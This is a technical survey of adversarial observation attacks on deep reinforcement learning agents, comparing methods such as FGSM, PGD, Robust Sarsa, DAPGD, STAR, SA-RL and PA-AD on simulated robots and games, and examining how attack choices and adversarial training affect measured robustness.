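People don't normally watch a robot's joint readings, so the usual argument for a small radius in image attacks, that nobody will notice the change, does not apply to them. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes attacks on the four-legged robot Aliengo, nevertheless says that a smaller ε "ensures better imperceptibility". A program that checks whether successive angles and speeds agree might flag a tiny inconsistency and miss a larger change that fits the robot's movement. In the paper's measurements, as ε grew,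 every attack reduced the robot's reward and speed and made it fall more often.

Sensor accuracy would be a better basis for a radius, and Zhang and colleagues mention bounded measurement errors as an example of an allowed set. Such a bound still describes the worst errors rather than typical ones. At a radius of 0.05, random noise lowered the return of their ordinary PPO agent for Walker2d only from 4,620 to 4,480, while their strongest attack lowered it to 914.

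Radii also can't be compared across robots. For each robot, this table gives the agent with the highest worst-case return in the tests by Andam and colleagues. All three agents were trained with a method that maximises the return while limiting the estimated loss under attack.

| Robot | Radius | Return without attack | Lowest return under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4% |
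| Hopper | 0.075 | 2,617 | 1,487 | 43% |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 5,585 | 4,644 | 17% |

HalfCheetah is attacked with the largest radius but loses the least reward. A likely reason is that a fall ends the episode for Hopper and Walker2d but not for HalfCheetah, so a single mistake reduces their reward more.

### When the radius is too large

If the radius ε is large enough, an attack can defeat even the best possible agent. When two states call for different actions but their observations are no more than 2ε apart, the attacker can show the agent the midpoint between those observations in both states. An agent without memory can't tell which state it is in, so it must respond to both in the same way. In Pong, with pixels from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 lets the attacker replace every frame with the same uniform grey, and no training could help an agent that sees only grey frames.

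*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) defines the "intrinsic state neighbourhood" of a state as the set of states that share its optimal action. If the attacker can only show observations from this set, an agent that takes the best action for whatever it sees will still act correctly. A radius is safe in this sense when the ball of that radius around each state fits inside the state's neighbourhood.

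An earlier version of the theory, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), assumes that the attack never changes the best action in any state, because exceptions are rare in real tasks. This can't be exactly true near a boundary where the best action switches. When the Pong paddle is almost level with the ball, a tiny shift can change the best move from "up" to "down", however small ε is. Such cases are often harmless because the two moves are about equally good there. They become serious when the values of the actions differ sharply on either side of the boundary, as at the edge of a cliff. The 2025 paper instead defines the attacker as limited to nearby states with the same best action. This makes the theory cleaner, but it excludes attacks across the boundary that a fixed radius would allow.

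A radius can also be too large for an agent to learn under constant attack, even though a good policy exists at that radius. Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper agent under attack at every step, with a radius of 0.075. Even without an attack, it had a return of only 6, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. But one of their SA-PPO agents, trained with the same radius, scored 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under the strongest attack. SA-PPO raises the radius gradually from zero over the first three quarters of training.

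### Attacks that adjust their own strength

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, adapts attack strength to the agent's situation instead of to the stage of training. In its example, an agent can recover from heavy interference on open ground, but the same interference makes a narrow bridge practically impossible to cross. The agent should learn to avoid the bridge if there is another route, but otherwise the attack has to weaken there or the agent will learn nothing.

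The method sets a minimum return that must remain achievable. Let Q_clean be the best achievable return without an attack, after a given action in a given state, and Q_worst the best achievable return under the strongest allowed attack. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if a policy adapted to it can still achieve

Q_worst + α · (Q_clean − Q_worst)

If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 achievable. An α of 1 requires the full clean return to remain achievable, and an α of 0 allows the strongest attack.

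The value of α also affects when an agent should prefer a safer route. Roughly, it should do so when the route's advantage in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the clean return it loses. If the safer route scores 10 points lower without an attack, it must score more than 15 points higher in the worst case when α is 0.6, but only about 4.3 points higher when α is 0.3.

Nobody can compute the exact values for a complex task, so the method estimates them with neural networks. For attacks on observations, each step of training runs as follows:

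1. A one-step gradient attack chooses the direction of the perturbation. In the main experiments, this is the attack through the agent's critic described earlier, with an ℓ2 bound.
2. A network estimates the return for 40 possible strengths. A second network estimates the returns for no attack and for the maximum strength of 0.3, which together give the minimum that must remain achievable.
3. The method finds the largest strength whose estimated return stays above this minimum.
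4. It draws the actual strength at random, with a 99% chance of staying below that limit. Most draws are much weaker, but a few can reach 0.5.

The estimates refer to a slowly updated copy of the agent, since the best possible policy is unknown. The networks keep learning because estimates for an earlier version of the agent would soon be wrong.

The experiments used a SAC agent trained on HalfCheetah for 20 million steps without attacks. With the agent held fixed, a lower α produced stronger attacks and lower returns, as intended. The researchers then trained agents for another 30 million steps under attack and tested them at fixed attack strengths from 0 to 0.2. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well across that range of strengths, and 0.6 worked best.

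Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength but poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Training with random strengths made agents robust to a wider range. Under the critic-based attack, the agent with α = 0.6 did better than those trained with random strengths, with and without perturbations. Under the other attacks, agents trained for a particular strength sometimes did slightly better than the α = 0.6 agent at that strength, but worse without an attack or under stronger ones.

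The evidence is still narrow, covering one robot and three training runs per setting, with only single-step test attacks. The attack strengths are also smaller than they may look next to the customary radius. An ℓ2 strength of 0.3 spread evenly over HalfCheetah's 17 readings changes each by 0.073, about half of the usual 0.15 if the readings have the same scale. The results support varying the strength during training, but they don't show how these agents would perform against a learned adversary at the customary radius. The adaptive attack also couldn't rank two agents fairly, because it would attack each at a different strength.

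## When does a one-step sign attack make an agent look safer than it is?

An agent that keeps its return under FGSM may be robust, or the attack may have missed a harmful observation within the radius. FGSM can miss one because it takes only a single gradient step, or because its loss measures something other than lost return. More gradient steps can fix the first problem, but they don't help when the loss leads the agent to harmless actions.

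### A case where one step goes wrong

Suppose an observation has two inputs, and the attacker can change them by a and b, each between −1 and 1. The loss is

L = a + b − 3ab

Without an attack, a and b are both 0, and so is the loss. The gradient of the loss is 1 − 3b with respect to a and 1 − 3a with respect to b. Both equal 1 at the origin, so FGSM raises both inputs as far as the limit allows. The linear approximation gives a loss of 2 at that point, but the actual loss is −1, lower than without an attack.

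| Perturbation (a, b) | Loss |
|---|---|
| (1, 1), chosen by FGSM | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | −5 |

No point inside the square gives a loss above 3, because L is linear in each variable when the other is fixed and therefore peaks at a corner. Both of the best perturbations move every input by the full amount, so a sign-only attack could produce either one. FGSM misses them because it uses the gradient at the origin for the whole square, even though raising a increases the loss only while b is below 1/3.

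### Taking many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) checks the gradient again as it goes. Under an ℓ∞ bound it works like this:

1. Start at the true observation, or at a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input by a small step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If any input is now more than ε from its true value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
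5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, K.

FGSM is PGD with K = 1, a step size of ε and a start at the true observation. Under an ℓ2 bound, PGD usually steps along the rescaled gradient instead of its sign, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

Small steps alone do not solve the example. From the origin, the two gradient components are equal, so a and b rise together and stay equal. Very small steps along the raw gradient stall at (1/3, 1/3), where both components are zero and the loss is only 1/3. This is a saddle point because the loss falls in both directions along the diagonal but rises away from the diagonal on either side. Sign steps of 0.1 bounce between (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4).

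A random start breaks the symmetry. From (0.1, −0.2), sign steps of 0.1 first raise both inputs to (0.4, 0.1). There the gradient component for b turns negative, so a keeps rising while b falls. The path reaches (1, −1) after 14 steps. But one random start may not be enough. From (0.01, 0.02), the same attack ends up alternating between (0.31, 0.32) and (0.41, 0.42), so careful tests use several starts and keep the most harmful result.

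The step size matters too. Zhang and colleagues typically use a step of ε/K in their Atari attacks, so K steps from the true observation cannot leave the allowed range. But an input then reaches the edge of that range only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If three of ten steps go the other way, the input ends only 0.4ε from its true value. In the example, ten steps of 0.1 from (0.1, −0.2) end at (1, −0.6), with a loss of 2.2 instead of 3. Six steps of 0.25 from the same start reach (1, −1), because they can cover enough distance to make up for a change of direction.

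### What a large benchmark found

In June 2026, Mohan and colleagues published a benchmark built with their library RoAd-RL. They trained six agents, using DQN, PPO and SAC on LunarLander and on Highway, a driving task. They combined each agent with four attack settings and eight defence settings, giving 192 configurations. They ran each configuration for 40 episodes at every combination of five radii and three random seeds, which is 600 episodes per configuration and 115,200 in total.

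Those totals overstate how much we can learn about attacks from the benchmark. Forty-eight configurations had no attack, and only 18 paired an attack with an undefended agent. The table below gives the normalised areas for those 18, where 1 means no loss. JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack) changes only the most influential inputs, by default two per iteration.

| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
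|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

The SAC agent for LunarLander is the clearest example of a one-step test making an agent look safer than it is. It appears to lose 3% of its return under FGSM, but it loses 41% under PGD. Mohan and colleagues call JSMA the weakest attack on LunarLander, which is true for DQN and PPO, but FGSM was the weakest against SAC by a wide margin.

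It is less clear that the single step caused the gap. The library limits attacks on continuous-action agents such as SAC by the ℓ2 norm, but it defines FGSM by the sign formula. LunarLander has eight inputs, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation of length √8 · ε, or about 2.8ε. If FGSM used that formula, its perturbations were larger than PGD's limit but did much less damage. If it rescaled the sign vector to length ε, each input moved by about 0.35ε. If it followed the raw gradient, the score of 0.967 isn't for a sign attack. In each case FGSM missed a weakness that PGD found, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the single step from that of the sign.

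For the DQN agent on LunarLander, the order reverses and FGSM does more damage than PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single gradient step is enough to move the observation into a region where the agent acts differently. This could explain why FGSM works, but not why PGD does less damage, since PGD could have reached the same point. One likely reason is PGD's small step size. The library's default is ten steps of ε/10, so any input whose gradient changes sign along the way ends up short of the limit, while FGSM always moves the full distance.

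The loss could also be responsible. Both attacks try to make the agent's preferred action less likely, and PGD might do that better but cause a less harmful mistake. Comparing the losses the two attacks reach on the same frames would settle the matter. If PGD's loss is lower, its search failed, and if it is higher, the loss predicts the return poorly. The difference could also be chance, because the published scores have no error bars and come from one trained agent. Until someone runs that comparison, the score to quote for this agent is 0.793, the lowest under any of the attacks.

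### When a perfect score is suspicious

The PPO agent for Highway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack. It also scored 1.000 with each of the six defences in the published results, although those defences alter the observations. One averages the last three observations, one rounds every input to 16 levels, and one replaces observations that look suspicious. Replacing suspicious observations cut the SAC agent's score on Highway to between 0.15 and 0.17.

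A failed attack can't explain this, because the defences change the input without using any gradient. More likely, the agent takes much the same action whatever it receives. The library fixes the random seed of each episode, so an agent whose actions never change will repeat its return exactly. Such an agent is robust only because it ignores its input, as Zhang and colleagues' random policy did. Feeding it random observations and counting how often it takes each action would confirm this in a few minutes.

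Attacks left the score of Highway's SAC agent at 1.002 to 1.004, but averaging its last three observations cut the score to between 0.53 and 0.55, so the agent clearly relies on its observations. Mohan and colleagues describe it as largely robust to the attacks, but the largest radius they tested was 0.05. Under an ℓ2 bound, a perturbation of that length spread evenly over Highway's 25 inputs changes each by 0.01, so the test may have been too mild to show whether the agent is robust.

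The benchmark's results for defences also need careful interpretation, because its attacks do not account for the defence. Each attack computes its perturbation from the agent's own network, and the defence then processes the altered observation. Averaging raised the LunarLander SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but an attacker who knew about the averaging could apply the same perturbation three times in a row, and the average would leave it intact.

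### Gradients that lead nowhere

A network has *masked gradients* when harmful observations exist within the radius but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Both FGSM and PGD can then fail, and the agent looks robust for the wrong reason. Masking has several common causes:

- Rounding: a defence that rounds its input has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attack computed through it has no direction to follow.
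- Saturation: if the preferred action's Q-value is 20 higher than the others, the softmax gives each of those a probability of about two in a billion. The gradient becomes so small that rounding errors can dominate it, and a sign-only attack turns even those errors into full-sized changes.
- Randomness: if the network or a defence adds fresh noise at every pass, successive gradients may contradict each other.
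- Sharp bends: the gradient at the true observation may be accurate but hold only over a tiny distance, as in an extreme version of the two-variable example.

Several checks that take little compute can reveal a failed attack. PGD should reach at least as high a loss as FGSM, and adding steps and random starts should eventually stop changing the result. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari agents, the returns fell no further.

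A gradient attack should do at least as much harm as random noise of the same radius. But one of Zhang and colleagues' Hopper agents, trained with SA-PPO, scored 3,080 under random noise and 3,666 under an attack that used the gradient of PPO's own value estimates. The higher score is better evidence that the attack was weak than that the agent was robust.

The return should also collapse at a very large radius, where the attacker can hide everything the agent needs to see. If it doesn't, either the attack is broken or the agent, like the one on Highway, ignores its input. Finally, it helps to run an attack that doesn't use the tested agent's gradients, such as a random search or perturbations computed on another agent. If that attack succeeds where PGD fails, the agent has a weakness that its gradients don't reveal.

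### Best action or worst action?

Even a perfect search finds only what the loss asks for. Where the first attacks on Atari agents made the preferred action less likely, the attack by Pattanaik and colleagues makes the worst action, a_w, more likely. It minimises

J = −log π(a_w|s)

They define an adversarial attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action, a_w, more likely, and prove that minimising J gives the optimal attack in this sense. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the smallest J corresponds to the largest probability of a_w. The proof assumes that the agent's Q-values are close to correct. It doesn't show that the attack minimises the return, since "optimal" refers only to the probability of one action at one step.

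In the earlier Pong example, "down", "stay" and "up" had probabilities of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, and the attack on the preferred action raised the Q-values of both "stay" and "up". To make "up" more likely, the attacker instead follows

0.74 · ∇Q(up) − 0.39 · ∇Q(down) − 0.35 · ∇Q(stay)

which lowers "stay" as well. This loss can fail in its own way. If the probabilities become 0.37, 0.31 and 0.32, "up" is more likely than before, but a DQN agent still moves down and loses nothing. Lowering the preferred action would at least have changed the move.

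Pattanaik and colleagues reduce this risk by testing several perturbations before applying one. Their attack computes the gradient once, at the true observation, and tries random distances along that direction. For each distance, it finds the action the agent would take and that action's Q-value in the true state. It then applies the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. The attack searches along a single line, so it isn't PGD, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as an adaptation of it.

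This attack did the most damage on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. A cruder version, which tries perturbations in random directions and keeps the one that leads to the lowest Q-value, came second. Both did more damage than either the FGSM attack from the Atari work or a version that followed the gradient for the same number of steps and used its final point.

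These results are clearer evidence for testing candidates than for the new loss. Random perturbations beat FGSM once the attacker could choose among them, even though they don't use the worst-action loss. The tasks also favour random search. The pole has four inputs and the car has two, so a modest number of samples covers the space well. The same number of samples would cover almost none of the space of Atari observations, which have 28,224 values each.

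The random search also tested for gradient masking. Agents that estimated Q-values with smooth bell-shaped functions instead of a deep network resisted the attacks better. They also held up against the random search, which uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their resistance.

### Changing the action as much as possible

For a robot there may be no single best or worst action, only forces that vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues' *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the agent's action distribution most. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the agent draws a force from a bell curve with mean μ and a fixed spread σ, the divergence is

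(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))² / (2σ²)

where ŝ is the altered observation.

FGSM can't maximise this loss because the loss has zero gradient at the true observation, as does the squared error described earlier. For example, if an agent's mean force were twice its single input, changing the input by η would give a squared difference of 4η². The slope of this is 8η, which is zero at η = 0. Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM would leave the observation unchanged and every agent would pass the test. The MAD attack avoids this by adding random noise to its steps, which moves it away from the point where the gradient is zero.

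A large change in the agent's action isn't necessarily harmful, so Zhang and colleagues' other new attack uses estimated returns. It builds on Pattanaik and colleagues' attack on agents with a critic. That attack computes the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value of the agent's action in the state it wrongly believes it is in. Zhang and colleagues point out that the action takes effect in the true state, s, so the attacker should minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)) instead.

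PPO poses a further problem because its critic estimates only how good a state is, not how good each action is. An attacker who minimises that estimate finds an observation that looks bad, such as one showing a robot about to fall. The agent may respond sensibly to the apparent danger, and its response may do no harm in the true state.

### Learning a better critic

Zhang and colleagues' *Robust Sarsa* attack trains a new critic for the purpose. Sarsa is an older method that estimates Q-values from an agent's actual behaviour: the state, action and reward at one step, and the state and action at the next. The attack works as follows:

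1. Run the finished agent without an attack and record its steps.
2. Train a network Q to satisfy Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action.
3. During this training, penalise the network if a small change in the action can change its estimate sharply.
4. At each step of the attacked episode, use the gradient of this critic to find an observation that leads to a low-value action.

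The penalty matters because an agent usually takes similar actions in a given state, so the critic is trained on few examples of the alternatives. Its estimates for them can fluctuate sharply, and the gradient then points in a misleading direction. Adding the penalty lowered a PPO agent's return under attack from 2,757 to 779 on Hopper and from 2,225 to 914 on Walker2d. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 376 inputs, the penalty weakened the attack, raising the return from 716 to 1,036.

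The next table gives the returns of ordinary PPO agents under each attack. For a given robot, all the attacks had the same ℓ∞ radius. The gradient attacks also all stepped in the direction of the gradient's sign, so the differences between them come mainly from the loss each one used.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | PPO's own critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | MAD and Robust Sarsa combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
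| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

The Walker2d agent loses 80% of its return under Robust Sarsa but keeps more than 96% under three of the five attacks, so those three alone would suggest that it is robust. The MAD attack barely affects Walker2d but greatly reduces the return on Humanoid, so an attack loss that works on one robot may not work on another.

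An even starker case is a pole-balancing agent trained with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that resembles SAC but has no randomness in its policy). It scored 1,000 both without an attack and under attacks based on random noise, its own critic, MAD, and MAD combined with Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa alone reduced the score to 92, so adding the MAD loss had made the attack weaker.

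Robust Sarsa is still a myopic attack, because its critic learns from unattacked episodes and so estimates the value of each bad action as if the agent will see correctly afterwards. A learned adversary avoids this limitation because it is trained on the return of whole attacked episodes.

### Attacks from 2025

In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified a problem with how PGD is usually applied to agents that sample their actions from a distribution. The attack draws one action for the true observation and one for the altered observation, and tries to increase the squared difference between them, but much of that difference is due to chance. If the perturbation shifts the mean force by 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the difference between two draws has the correct sign only about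 56% of the time.

Their alternative, DAPGD (distribution-aware PGD), compares the whole distributions. It maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which for a list of actions is

−ln Σ √(π(a|s) · π(a|ŝ))

with the sum running over all the actions. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. For forces, an integral replaces the sum. The attack begins with a little random noise, because this distance too has a zero gradient at the true observation.

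Duan and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated racing car in three tasks: reaching a goal, driving in a circle and pressing buttons. The agents were trained with TRPO, and all attacks had a radius of 0.1. TPGD in the table is a version of PGD that maximises the KL divergence, much as MAD does.

| Task | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps | TPGD, 100 steps | DAPGD, 100 steps |
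|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 20.7 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

On the Circle task, an FGSM test would find damage of 3%, and a hundred steps of PGD with the same kind of loss function would seem to confirm it. Changing the loss function raises the damage to about 20%. The extra steps gave false reassurance because the loss function was flawed in both attacks.

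With 50 steps, PGD did less harm than FGSM on all three tasks. The step size can't be the reason this time, because 50 steps of 2/255 add up to almost four times the radius. The random draws are a likelier cause. FGSM makes one full-sized move, which can do damage whether it pushes the steering too far left or too far right. PGD draws a new action at each step, so its moves may partly cancel out.

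Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD reduced the reward by 18.67% more on average than the next-best attack, but most of that advantage comes from the Button task. The advantage was 44.7% on Button, where results also varied widely between runs, but only 6.5% on Goal and 4.8% on Circle. There is also a mathematical reason to expect DAPGD to perform much like TPGD. For two normal distributions with the same fixed spread, the KL divergence used by TPGD is exactly four times the Bhattacharyya distance used by DAPGD, so their gradients have the same signs. If the agents' spread didn't depend on the observation, as in Zhang and colleagues' PPO agents, the gain came from using the whole distribution and hardly at all from the choice of distance.

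*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps the sign of the gradient but moves inputs by different amounts. Its attack, STAR, trains a network to divide the inputs into important and unimportant ones. Important inputs move by βε and the others by (1 − β)ε, where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.75, for example, an important joint angle moves three times as far as an unimportant one. The network learns from the robot's reward under attack, so STAR also changes the attack's objective.

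The researchers compared it with other attacks on two simulated four-legged robots. This table shows the drop in average reward per step. PGD took 20 steps of ε/20 each.

| Robot | Radius | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo | 0.025 | 1.5% | 13.0% | 25.5% | 33.9% |
| ANYmal | 0.1 | 1.1% | 17.0% | 29.5% | 37.4% |

The published percentages for ANYmal are higher (45.4% for STAR, for example) because they divide the drop in reward by Aliengo's clean reward. The figures above divide it by ANYmal's own, which doesn't change the ranking. PGD did almost twice as much damage as FGSM on both robots, even with the small step size that may have limited it on LunarLander.

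STAR concentrated its changes on the body's orientation and the front legs, but this selectivity can't fully explain its success. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each input separately, so changing one input by less than ε doesn't allow a larger change to another, and on a linear loss it can only weaken the attack. STAR must therefore benefit from nonlinearity in the agent's response, from training on the reward, or from both. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

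A related method from the same group restores some of the information that the sign discards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets β from the size of the gradients. (The "mask" in the title selects inputs and is unrelated to gradient masking.) The method computes the important inputs' share of the average gradient, a number between 0 and 1, and passes it through a sigmoid function. By that formula, β always lies between 0.5 and 0.73, although the paper says it approaches 1 when the important inputs dominate. Even an input that hardly matters therefore moves by more than a quarter of the radius.

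### Does training against FGSM help?

The obvious defence against an attack is to train the agent on it. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* tried this in 2017 with an A3C agent that had already mastered Pong. The researchers continued its training with either random noise or an FGSM perturbation on every frame until it played well again. They then froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM at radii of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

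After retraining with enough noise or a large enough perturbation, the agent withstood FGSM, even at much larger or smaller radii than it had trained on. The researchers warned that slower attacks based on optimisation might still succeed, but did not test any.

One experiment mapped the agent's actions around a single frame, with the FGSM direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. The original agent's map was a patchwork in which tiny changes to the frame switched the action. After retraining, the patches seemed even smaller. This suggests that retraining had made the FGSM perturbation harmless without making the agent's behaviour smoother in general. The evidence is weak, however, because it covers only one frame and two directions. The agent also chooses its actions at random, and each point on the map shows the most common action in only seven draws, so some of the patchwork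 may be chance.

The two-variable example shows how an agent could learn to resist only FGSM. If training uses only the perturbation (1, 1), the agent learns to handle that point. A loss of −1 there and 3 at (1, −1) would look like complete success, because FGSM would never produce (1, −1).

Zhang and colleagues later used an existing method to train DQN agents with attacks on half of the frames, then tested them with ten steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255. In Pong, the score fell from 10.1 without an attack to −21 under PGD, and in Freeway it fell from 25.4 to 0. The training had made both agents worse at the game without protecting them. Because these were DQN agents, the result doesn't prove that the A3C agent from 2017 would have failed in the same way, but it shows that training with attacks doesn't guarantee protection against PGD.

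Training against an attack with a flawed loss can give an agent some protection against an attack with a better one. Duan and colleagues trained their racing cars for another five million steps under 50-step PGD and then attacked them with DAPGD. The lowest return rose from 20.0 to 21.2 on Goal, from 33.4 to 37.9 on Circle and from 5.4 to 7.5 on Button. Yet the retrained agents still scored lower under DAPGD than under the attack they had trained on, both on Goal (21.2 against 24.7) and on Button (7.5 against 9.3). On Circle, the retrained agent scored 39.9 under the attack it had trained on, less than the 41.4 the original agent had scored without that training.

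## What does an attacker gain by planning over a whole episode?

Robust Sarsa and the other myopic attacks ignore later perturbations. A small example shows that they can therefore be far weaker than the worst-case attack.

### A bridge and a dead end

Suppose an agent reaches a fork with three routes. The main road gives a return of 10, a narrow bridge 9 and a dead end 4. An attacker can make the agent take any route by altering what it sees at the fork. On the bridge, a second perturbation can make the agent step over the edge, for a return of −10. The other two routes are safe whatever the agent sees.

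| Route | Return if the agent then sees correctly | Lowest return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 10 |
| Bridge | 9 | −10 |
| Dead end | 4 | 4 |

A critic trained on unattacked episodes learns the first column of returns, so an attack that minimises its estimate sends the agent into the dead end, for a return of 4. An attack that only makes the main road less likely would send the agent to the bridge only by luck. A planner computes the second column by working backwards from the last decision. It sends the agent to the bridge, even though the critic would estimate that this step lowers the return by only 1.

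The gap has no upper limit. If the fall gave a return of −1,000, the critic-based attack would still end with a return of 4. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021; a different team from Sun, Liu and colleagues) prove that four common kinds of step-by-step attack can miss the worst case even with a perfect search. These attacks make the best action less likely, make the worst action more likely, minimise the Q-value, or change the action probabilities as much as possible. The proofs rely on tiny artificial tasks, so only experiments can show how much an attacker gains by planning in a real game.

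### The attacker's own reinforcement-learning problem

If the agent no longer learns, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process:

- State: the true state s.
- Action: the false observation ŝ, which must lie within the radius ε of s.
- Transition: the agent draws its action from π(·|ŝ), and the environment responds. The probability of reaching state s′ is Σ_a π(a|ŝ) · p(s′|s, a), where p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.
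- Reward: the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

In Pong, a false frame might lower the probability of "down" from 0.9 to 0.2. For the attacker, showing that frame is a move after which the paddle goes down 20% of the time. If the agent then loses the point, it receives −1 and the attacker receives +1. The attacker's return is the negative of the agent's, so an attacker that maximizes its own return minimizes the agent's.

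The standard theory of Markov decision processes applies to this formulation. Under mild conditions, such a process has an optimal policy that uses neither memory nor randomness. The strongest attacker against a fixed agent without memory is therefore a fixed rule that assigns one false observation to each true state, so the SA-MDP's assumption that h depends only on the current state does not weaken the attacker here. If the agent has memory, the attacker may need memory too.

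The 2020 SA-MDP paper contained this result but no attack based on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), largely the same group, developed one in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They began with a small grid world that they could solve exactly. The agent earned +1 at a target and −1 at each trap, and the attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. Without an attack, the agent went straight to the target, but the optimal attacker made it walk into a trap repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward under this attack as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted total. With their discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return can't fall below −10.

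This agent used a table of exact values instead of a neural network, so the failure must come from the policy itself and not from a network that reacts too sharply to small changes. A controller with memory, in the form of eight internal states, earned nearly the full reward against the same attacker. But that attacker had learned to fool the first agent, and one trained against the controller might have been more effective.

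### SA-RL: learning the perturbation directly

Larger tasks have too many states to solve exactly, so Zhang and colleagues train a neural network as the attacker. Later papers call the method SA-RL. Training works as follows:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ.
2. The method clips s + Δ so that no input differs from its true value by more than ε.
3. The agent acts on the result, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state.
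4. The attacker records the state, the perturbation, the reward −r and the next state.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network, and the cycle starts again.

The attacker needs to run the agent many times but doesn't need its gradients. Zhang and colleagues call the trained attacker "optimal" in quotation marks because the theoretical guarantee applies to the best solution of the decision process, which a neural network may not find.

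On HalfCheetah, an ordinary PPO agent had a return of 7,117 without an attack and 489 under Robust Sarsa. Under SA-RL its return was −660, because the robot ran backwards. A myopic test such as Robust Sarsa can be very misleading. Another HalfCheetah agent, which had memory but no robust training, kept about half its return under Robust Sarsa (2,899 of 5,609) but fell to −886 under SA-RL.

Training agents against a myopic attack sometimes made them more vulnerable to an attack that plans ahead. Zhang and colleagues trained agents against the critic-based attack of Pattanaik and colleagues. Under SA-RL, a planning attack, these agents' returns fell to 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d, compared with 636 and 1,086 for ordinary PPO agents. But on HalfCheetah, the same training raised the return under SA-RL from −660 to 447.

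### PA-AD: a director and an actor

An SA-RL attacker has to choose a value for every input at every step. A Hopper agent has 11 inputs, but an Atari agent that sees four frames has 28,224. Most of those choices are redundant, since a false observation affects the game only through the action the agent takes, and Atari games have at most 18 actions.

Sun and colleagues use this in PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which has two components. The *director* is a network trained by reinforcement learning that takes the true state as input and outputs a target change in the agent's action probabilities. The *actor*, unrelated to the "actor" in soft actor-critic, is a short optimisation that uses the agent's gradients to find an observation that produces this change. Because it needs those gradients, PA-AD is a white-box attack.

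What the director outputs depends on the agent:

- If the agent always takes its preferred action, as DQN does, the director names a target action. The actor tries to make that action's probability exceed every other by as much as possible.
- If the agent draws its actions at random from its policy, the director gives a direction, with one number per action. The numbers sum to zero because the probabilities must still sum to one. In Pong, (−0.5, 0, 0.5) would mean moving probability from "down" to "up".
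- If the agent controls a robot, the director names target forces, and the actor brings the agent's output as close to them as it can.

For random agents, the actor maximises

‖π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s)‖ + λ · cos(π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s), d)

where d is the director's direction. The first term rewards a large change in the probabilities and the second a change in the right direction. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments, and values from 0.2 to 5 gave similar results. Like the MAD loss, this formula offers no usable gradient at the true observation, so the search has to start slightly away from it.

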